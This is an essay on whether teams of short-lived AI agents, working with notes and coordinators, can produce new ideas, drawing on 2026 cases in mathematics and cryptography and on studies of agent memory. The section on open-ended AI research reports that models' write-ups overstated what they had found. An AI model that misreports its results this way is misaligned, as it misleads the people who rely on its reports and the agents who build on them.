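The problem involves *m*³ points, each labelled with three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* from 0 to *m* − 1. From any point you can move by adding 1 to one of the numbers, going back to 0 after *m* − 1. For *m* = 3, there are 27 points and 81 one-way moves. The task is to divide all the moves among three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had solved the case *m* = 3, and Stappers had found solutions by computer for every *m* from 4 to 16, but they wanted a general rule.

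Stappers told Claude to record each exploration in a file called plan.md before starting the next. Claude tried simple formulas, which failed, and an exhaustive search, which was too slow. In exploration 15 it sorted the points into layers according to *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. Every move leads from one layer to the next, so the problem became choosing moves layer by layer. Random search then found solutions for particular values of *m*, but after exploration 25 Claude concluded that such searches would never give a general construction. Exploration 27 came close, with conflicts at only 3(*m* − 1) points, or 24 out of 729 when *m* = 9. Two explorations later, Claude ruled that approach out.

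In exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that random search had found in exploration 20. It noticed that within each layer, the choice of move depended on only one of the three numbers. Exploration 31 turned this pattern into a program that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The rule for the first round trip is short:

- In layer *s* = 0, add 1 to *i* if *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise to *k*.
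- In the layers between the first and the last, add 1 to *k* if *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise to *j*.
- In layer *s* = *m* − 1, add 1 to *j* if *i* is greater than 0, and otherwise to *k*.

This had taken about an hour. Stappers checked the program for every odd *m* up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for all odd *m* above 1. He also showed that exactly 760 solutions of the same general form work for all those values. So Claude had the idea, but Knuth, who had known the subject for decades, explained why it works.

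It is hard to tell how much the notes contributed, because nobody ran the same session without them. They were also patchy, because Claude sometimes stopped on errors, some results were lost in the restarts, and Stappers had to remind it repeatedly to update the file. The pattern was in the old solution, so a summary recording only that random search had succeeded would not have preserved it.

For even values of *m*, Claude had found solutions for 4, 6 and 8 but no way to generalise them. When Stappers asked it to continue after the odd case, it got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its test programs correctly, so he stopped. According to a slide deck about Knuth's note, another four hours on 3 March brought only partial progress. The next day Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-codex to find a construction for all even *m* from 8 upwards, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof. Ho both started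 fresh and used a different model, so we can't tell which mattered.

### Agents with and without notes

A fair test has to compare an agent that has its notes with the same agent without them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a third arm in which the agent gets the raw record of earlier work. If the raw record helps as much as the notes, the earlier information was useful but writing it up added nothing.

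*LabBook* (2026) comes close to this design. An agent had 30 rounds to improve its solutions to various problems. It rewrote a short set of notes as it went and could search a log of its exact programs and results. The researchers removed parts of this system. The table gives the final scores (higher is better) on two of the nine tasks, a geometry problem called Heilbronn Convex and a problem of planning pickups and deliveries.

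| What the agent had from earlier rounds | Geometry | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and a searchable log | 0.945 | 0.994 |
| Notes and the best earlier program | 0.899 | 0.794 |
| The log, but no lasting notes | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| The full history | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Notes, but no log | about 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Nothing | about 0.633 | 0.667 |

On these tasks, notes alone helped no more than starting from scratch every time. The log alone helped a lot, and adding notes made it more useful, apparently by helping the agent find the right entry. Giving the model the full history cost more than twice as much and didn't improve the overall result. This fits exploration 30, where the useful thing was an old result in full.

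Notes also matter more as work accumulates. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) measured how often an attempt in an automated research run beat every earlier one. In the first tenth of a run, the rate was 35 to 36 per cent under all three ways of handling past attempts. After that, it was 12.0 per cent with folding (which fits more past attempts into less text), 10.2 per cent with the ordinary set-up and 9.7 per cent with compaction. Folding makes catching up easier without hiding as much of the history, though its lead is small.

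Results from other kinds of work conflict. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate a mobile phone. One agent saved tips and shortcuts from earlier tasks, and its success rate over three attempts fell from 45 to 25 per cent when the researchers removed them. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no such benefit for a small coding agent, Gemma 4 31B. The agent seemed to forget things, since 53 of its 83 exact repeats of a command, question or file read came after a compaction. But reminding it of its last finding did not measurably change how often it solved the task. The paper also cites a benchmark in which 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a memory system did no better than the same model with memory off. Tips may carry over more easily between phone tasks than between software bugs.

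### How notes lose detail and mislead

An agent can destroy good notes in a single edit. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote all its notes after every task in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step it compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored with no notes.

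Details can also disappear slowly. In an example from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a model kept a running summary of what it knew about a user, including their favourite skincare brand. At session 8, the brand appeared 40 per cent of the way through the summary. By session 30, the summary had grown and the brand appeared 93 per cent of the way through. The next few versions exceeded the word limit, so the program cut off the end of each, and the brand was lost. By session 50, the only line that still mentioned skincare was about the drinking habits of a niece called Olivia. A reader of that summary could not have known that anything was missing.

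Zhang and colleagues prevent this by keeping the notes as separate items and never rewriting the whole set. Each item has a count of how often it has helped or done harm. The model draws lessons from each task and proposes a few changes, which ordinary code merges into the list, leaving the other items word for word as they were. The method beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6 per cent on agent tasks and 8.6 per cent on finance. Zhang and colleagues argue that people often learn best from short generalisations but that models do better with long, detailed notes. The *LabBook* results suggest a limit to this, since the full history did worse than a good selection from it.

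Preserving notes exactly also preserves their mistakes, so notes need filtering. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a software project of 633,446 lines in which an agent's memory system recorded 154 decisions and 186 dead ends. The person in charge kept only 59 of the decisions and 47 of the dead ends. The rejected notes weren't necessarily false. But a false report of a dead end does lasting harm, because it discourages anyone from trying again and finding the error. Even a true one can go out of date, as Wiles found when an approach he had abandoned completed his proof. Mishra-Sharma advises recording why something failed, which is useful because a later session can then check whether the reason still applies.

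### Learning the saxophone from instructions

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks better notes won't be enough to carry understanding between sessions. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from those. Patel argues that no student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

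Patel had a similar experience. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions improved after a few paragraphs as it picked up his preferences, but it lost this understanding by the end of the session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement the two of them had worked hard on, because the summary of their earlier work had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, so that an AI video editor, for instance, would know his taste after six months. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying in October 2025 that agents couldn't yet do the work of an employee or intern.

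The saxophone comparison underrates models in one way, because each student starts as a beginner and a trained model doesn't. Patel himself thought summaries would work better in software, which consists largely of text. His argument is strongest for skills people can't put into words, the kind Wei Dai thought HCH would lose.

One response is to make contexts longer, so that a model can retain for weeks what Patel saw it learn in an hour. Another is to improve the notes, which the experiments with itemised notes and searchable logs show is possible. Neither helps with knowledge that was never expressed as text.

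Developers can also train models on past work, which changes the weights. Patel was doubtful about this too, noting in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. But even if a model learns nothing during a job, its successor can train on the records. Distillation in Christiano's scheme works this way, and it could pass on patterns that nobody wrote down. It would be slow, though, because only the next model would benefit. A single research project may also provide too few examples to learn from.

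### How long is a short life now?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a working month (160 hours) in about nine more months and a working year (2,000 hours) in just under two years.

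The trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 27-hour figure describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent might therefore finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon, perhaps with several compactions. The horizon also doesn't limit what a series of sessions can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that agents have completed some very well-specified projects,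 such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

A long horizon is still evidence that a model can build on its own earlier work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are easy to split up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. But the people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day or Bob, the newcomer in Byrnes's example, so the time horizon doesn't measure what Alice learned in her months on the project.

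## Have teams of short-lived AI agents produced new ideas?

METR times AI agents on tasks that people have already done. In the second half of 2026, teams of agents solved problems that nobody had solved before. Some of the records are detailed enough to show where an idea came from. In the best-documented case, the idea came from an agent that ran for about three and a half hours. But all these agents started with broad knowledge of mathematics, and usually a person or another agent stayed with the project longer.

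### An idea from an agent with a narrow job

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, all of these zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single vertical line. While the hypothesis was open, mathematicians tried to prove that at least a certain share of the zeros lie on the line, and by 2026 they had proved it for 41.6 per cent.

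That summer Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner, whose messages were mostly variations on "keep going", told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share to 67.2 per cent.

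The paper on the result lists Claude as its author, and an appendix based on the session's transcript explains how the idea arose. The coordinating instance assigned 23 agents different approaches. Each agent had to write out its reasoning, name the first step it couldn't justify, and test its method on similar functions for which the hypothesis is false. Any method that seemed to prove the hypothesis for those functions had to contain a mistake. Most agents reported precise reasons why their approach couldn't work.

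One investigation revealed an odd feature of a standard formula, and the coordinator asked an agent, E2, whether this feature could limit the number of zeros off the line. E2 found that it couldn't, but then noticed that a similar calculation gave a minimum for the number of zeros on the line.

Leaving out technicalities, the argument is short. Mathematicians can build a matrix, a square table of numbers, from the zeros. A matrix of this kind has a list of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, which may be positive or negative. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair accounts for at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. E2's instructions were about the negative eigenvalues, but it counted the positive ones. If *s* of the *N* zeros are on the line, there are (*N* − *s*)/2 pairs, so the number of positive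 eigenvalues *P* satisfies

*P* ≤ *s* + (*N* − *s*)/2, which means that *s* ≥ 2*P* − *N*.

It remains to show that *P*, the number of positive eigenvalues, is large. If the sum of the eigenvalues is positive, *P* is at least the square of that sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1, this gives 16/6, or about 2.7, so at least three must be positive. For the zeta function, we can calculate both sums from the prime numbers without knowing where the zeros are, and the resulting lower bound on *P* is about three-quarters of *N*. So *s* is at least 2 × ¾*N* − *N*, which is half of all the zeros.

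Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, an annotated transcript of E2's work, shows that the agent ran for 3 hours 34 minutes and never used the internet. The coordinating Claude wrote E2's instructions, but they didn't suggest this route. The transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, so nobody can follow the moment of discovery. Even so, this is a good example of conceptual insight in a short-lived thinker, because E2 found a way of looking at a familiar object that made a better result attainable.

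### Checking E2's claim

The coordinator thought E2's jump to 50 per cent was probably a mistake, because mathematicians had needed 80 years to get past 41. It started three reviewers, who couldn't see one another's work, and told each to look for a particular flaw. None of them found one. A fourth reviewer repaired some approximations and found a simplification that the paper adopted. Another agent received only the statement of a key step and proved it in two new ways.

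A separate run, whose transcripts Anthropic also published, produced a stronger inequality that raised the figure from a half to two-thirds, and a refinement raised it to the final 67.2 per cent. So one agent produced the idea, and others tested and improved it. The reviewers were instances of the same model as E2 and might have missed the same errors, but a Lean proof has since confirmed the result.

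The result also depended heavily on earlier work by people. It combined a paper from 2000 by the mathematician Enrico Bombieri with more recent research on how zeros are spaced. Anthropic doesn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Cryptography, fluids and logic

The records of other discoveries contain less detail about individual agents. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two advances in the study of encryption, neither of which affects systems in use. In the first, the key idea came from a pair of agents. One rejected it too early as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The work took about 60 hours. The researcher in charge wasn't a specialist in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the project. In the simplest version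 of HCH, the agent that gave up would have reported failure to whoever had asked the question, and the other agent couldn't have argued with it.

In the second project, an agent read earlier agents' findings and others' criticisms of them. It then thought of the central idea and wrote a report, which later agents used to develop the rest. Finding the result took a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

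People played a larger role in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents.

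OpenAI's researchers had begun with several famous problems. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier one, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others. The announcement gives no running time for individual agents and doesn't identify the agent that had the decisive idea.

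The origin of the approach is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same subject. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about their progress and adopting their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said that its model had solved the easier problem independently, by totally different means. The final proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to train its models. Its researchers had started the project after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the great open problems, and such a rumour gives a team a reason to persist even if it is false.

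In October 2026 an internal Claude model came up with an important idea, the core of an algorithm for 3-SAT, with no human input. The 3-SAT problem gives a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no choices, each involving three of them, and asks whether any set of choices meets them all. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes this with a method whose exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. OpenAI also published a refutation, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The case is strong evidence that AI can have ideas of this quality, but weaker evidence that short-lived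 agents can, because a single instance that worked on the problem for a long time wouldn't have needed human input either.

### Months of work on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his statement. In it, he says he had the two of them try to combine two very different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, then guided them to the part of the real problem that resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe", and by the end it was far ahead of him.

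Alpöge gives one example out of tens. The proof derives from the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem about curves. The method uses polynomials that equal zero several times over at the same point, as (*x* − 1)³ does three times at *x* = 1. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten zeros at each point of interest, there can be at most ten such points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero ten times over. The toy problem led to the idea of imitating this with a chain of "theta lifts", a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that for a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain should have about √*X* links, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

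Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of the chain. The passage in Mowshowitz is less clear, because there Alpöge writes that the toy problem "led us" to consider chains and credits Claude by name only with the length. After months of conversation with Claude, Alpöge may not know exactly where an idea started.

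Alpöge had also prepared for the problem for much of his life. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes him recalling that he secretly planned, as a student, to work on it decades later, and that he tried to learn every tool it might require. His timeline of the proof covers six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November. So he kept track of the project as a whole, and he started with an unusually good idea of what might matter.

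Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI couldn't have done this alone. In a roughly comparable case, Sumner made much the same request in the summer, offered little except encouragement, and got a smaller result. But Alpöge had later models and could build on OpenAI's October announcement. Nobody has given the same models the same starting point without him, so we can only guess how much his guidance mattered.

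### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and not a single comment. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish. Independent checkers accepted the proof within days, so it is correct, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, points out that no human has read it through. He quotes Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge himself admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of it. (He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which many people repeated. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that he later called the number a joke.)

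This bears on Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky over whether one person has to hold a whole theory in mind. Alpöge kept the project going for months without holding all of it in mind, and it still produced a proof. But Yudkowsky also worried about systems that use ideas none of their members understand. This does little harm with a theorem, because Lean can check every step. A plan for building a safe AI would have no such checker, so somebody would have to understand it.

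Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original length. The shorter code doesn't explain the proof, but it makes an explanation easier to look for. Rubinstein, a number theorist, has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 statements but doesn't fully prove them.

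Another AI proof on the same subject, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was among 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The zeros all lie in a strip on either side of the famous line, and the hypothesis states that they keep at least some fixed distance from the strip's edges. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had worked through the argument within two weeks, partly because some of them had invented techniques it used. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but this one contained none and instead connected old ideas in a way nobody had noticed.

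Whether that counts as conceptual insight depends on how strictly one defines the term. The colours in the chessboard puzzle are familiar too, and the insight is to see that they matter. By that standard, the quasi-Riemann proof and E2's idea both qualify. Inventing a concept, as cryptographers did when they defined semantic security, is a stronger achievement, and none of these results is a clear example of it. The full Riemann proof might contain a new concept. In an interview in March, Terence Tao said mathematicians valued the problem because they expected a solution to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Williams (2026), who quotes him in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to know yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

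A readable proof doesn't always explain what the computer checked, either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't follow the written one. The Lean check establishes the theorem, but a person who studies the written proof may be learning a different argument, with steps that Lean never checked.

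### Research that no computer can mark

Agents have done much worse on some open-ended problems in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training AI that would match a recent human method they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

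In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

These failures don't show that short lives were to blame, because a long-lived agent with the same judgment might have done no better. Both studies also tested models weaker than the unreleased ones behind the mathematical discoveries, and agents built by Wen, Qiu and colleagues have succeeded in this field. But the failures do reveal a danger for a chain of short-lived workers. If one agent exaggerates a result, the next will build on it, and the field has no equivalent of Lean to catch the error. By contrast, four sceptical reviewers and eventually a proof checker tested E2's surprising claim.

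The two kinds of evidence were also selected differently. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues chose their questions and then reported how the models did, while companies mostly announce what worked. In September, OpenAI had its agents try every open Millennium Prize problem, and they solved one. The discoveries prove that agents can have such ideas, but they are a poor guide to how often an attempt succeeds.

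### An education that takes no time

E2 started with far more knowledge than Yudkowsky's agents, who know only arithmetic. Its idea relied on a nineteenth-century theorem about eigenvalues and on much more recent number theory. A person would need years of study to use either with confidence, but E2 could start almost immediately because most of this knowledge was already in its weights. The model had learned it once, during training, and every copy had it.

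The zeta result therefore shows that Yudkowsky's argument has less force against the agents that exist, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the agents he describes couldn't have produced the result in any number of days. Existing agents need to catch up only on what the project itself has discovered since they were trained. In the summer session, a coordinator could fit this in a brief. During the work on the Riemann proof, it grew for weeks, and it isn't clear how much of it a fresh instance of Claude could have absorbed before its context window filled up.

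The education also gives every copy the same prejudices. When Sumner asked for another attempt, the coordinating Claude first replied that believing harder wouldn't produce a proof. In the second cryptography project, the agents at first insisted that there was nothing to find. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI is. Left alone, all the copies might have given up for the same reason, like the doctors in Zollman's model who all abandon a treatment at once. People who knew less about the subject kept them going with just a few sentences.

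### Who stays with the project

HCH also has a coordinator: the Hugh who receives the original question decides what to ask first and how to interpret the answers. But he works for only about a day. The 2026 projects differ considerably in how long any one participant had to stay involved.

| Result | Who kept the thread | Life of one instance | Source of the key idea | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
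| Zeta bound | A coordinating Claude, for a day and a half | 3 h 34 min for E2 | E2 | The goal and encouragement |
| Cryptography, first result | The agents, with a researcher's advice | Unclear, but about 60 hours for the whole project | Two agents | Project management |
| Cryptography, second result | Agents' reports to later agents | Unclear | One agent, after reading the reports | The goal, software and a few prompts |
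| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's researchers | Not announced | Disputed | The choice of problem, and insights passed between groups |
| 3-SAT | Unclear | Unclear | A Claude model | Nothing towards the core algorithm |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, for months | Unclear | Alpöge and Claude | Long preparation, the toy problem and direction |

The zeta bound is the example closest to HCH. Its coordinator ran for little more than a day, and E2 ran for much less. The coordinator inherited a list of failed ideas from the first session, but a copy of Hugh could receive such a list too. The coordinator also did work that E2 couldn't have done from its position. It chose which directions to try, saw that a report about something else mattered more than the question it had asked, and decided which flaws the reviewers should look for. It did this even though its first judgment of the idea was wrong.

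The Riemann proof gives more support to the critics. Alpöge's contribution depended on years of learning what might matter, and he applied that knowledge over months. A critic can reasonably say that the largest result is also the one in which a single person stayed involved longest. One case can't show that such long involvement was necessary, particularly when the 3-SAT algorithm, also a top result, needed no person.

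Some long jobs can do without a coordinator if somebody has already worked out the method. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. Each call to a model proposed a single move, and the calls were repeated until one answer was three votes ahead. Suppose a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong and its errors are independent. Alone, it would have almost no chance of finishing. With this voting rule, even if all the wrong votes agree, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. But the researchers told the models which strategy to follow, so they divided only the execution of an existing idea, and the result is no evidence that insight can be divided in the same way.

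In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the writer Gwern proposed a system that would look for ideas without anyone directing it. While a model is idle, a program would repeatedly pick two concepts from the model's memory and ask it for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model would judge the answers and save the few good ones, which could be used in later combinations. Gwern was responding to Patel's question of why models that have memorised so much had not made discoveries by connecting what they know. The quasi-Riemann proof and the zeta bound are discoveries of that kind.

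Each thought in such a system would be brief and no thinker would have to last long, but there would be too many pairs to examine at length. A memory of 100,000 concepts contains about five billion pairs, and giving each one the three and a half hours that E2 had would take two million years of agent time. Quick judgments could discard most pairs, but they might also discard ideas like E2's, which the coordinating Claude thought was probably wrong. Claude's team needed only about 60 agents because each had a specific reason to look where it did.
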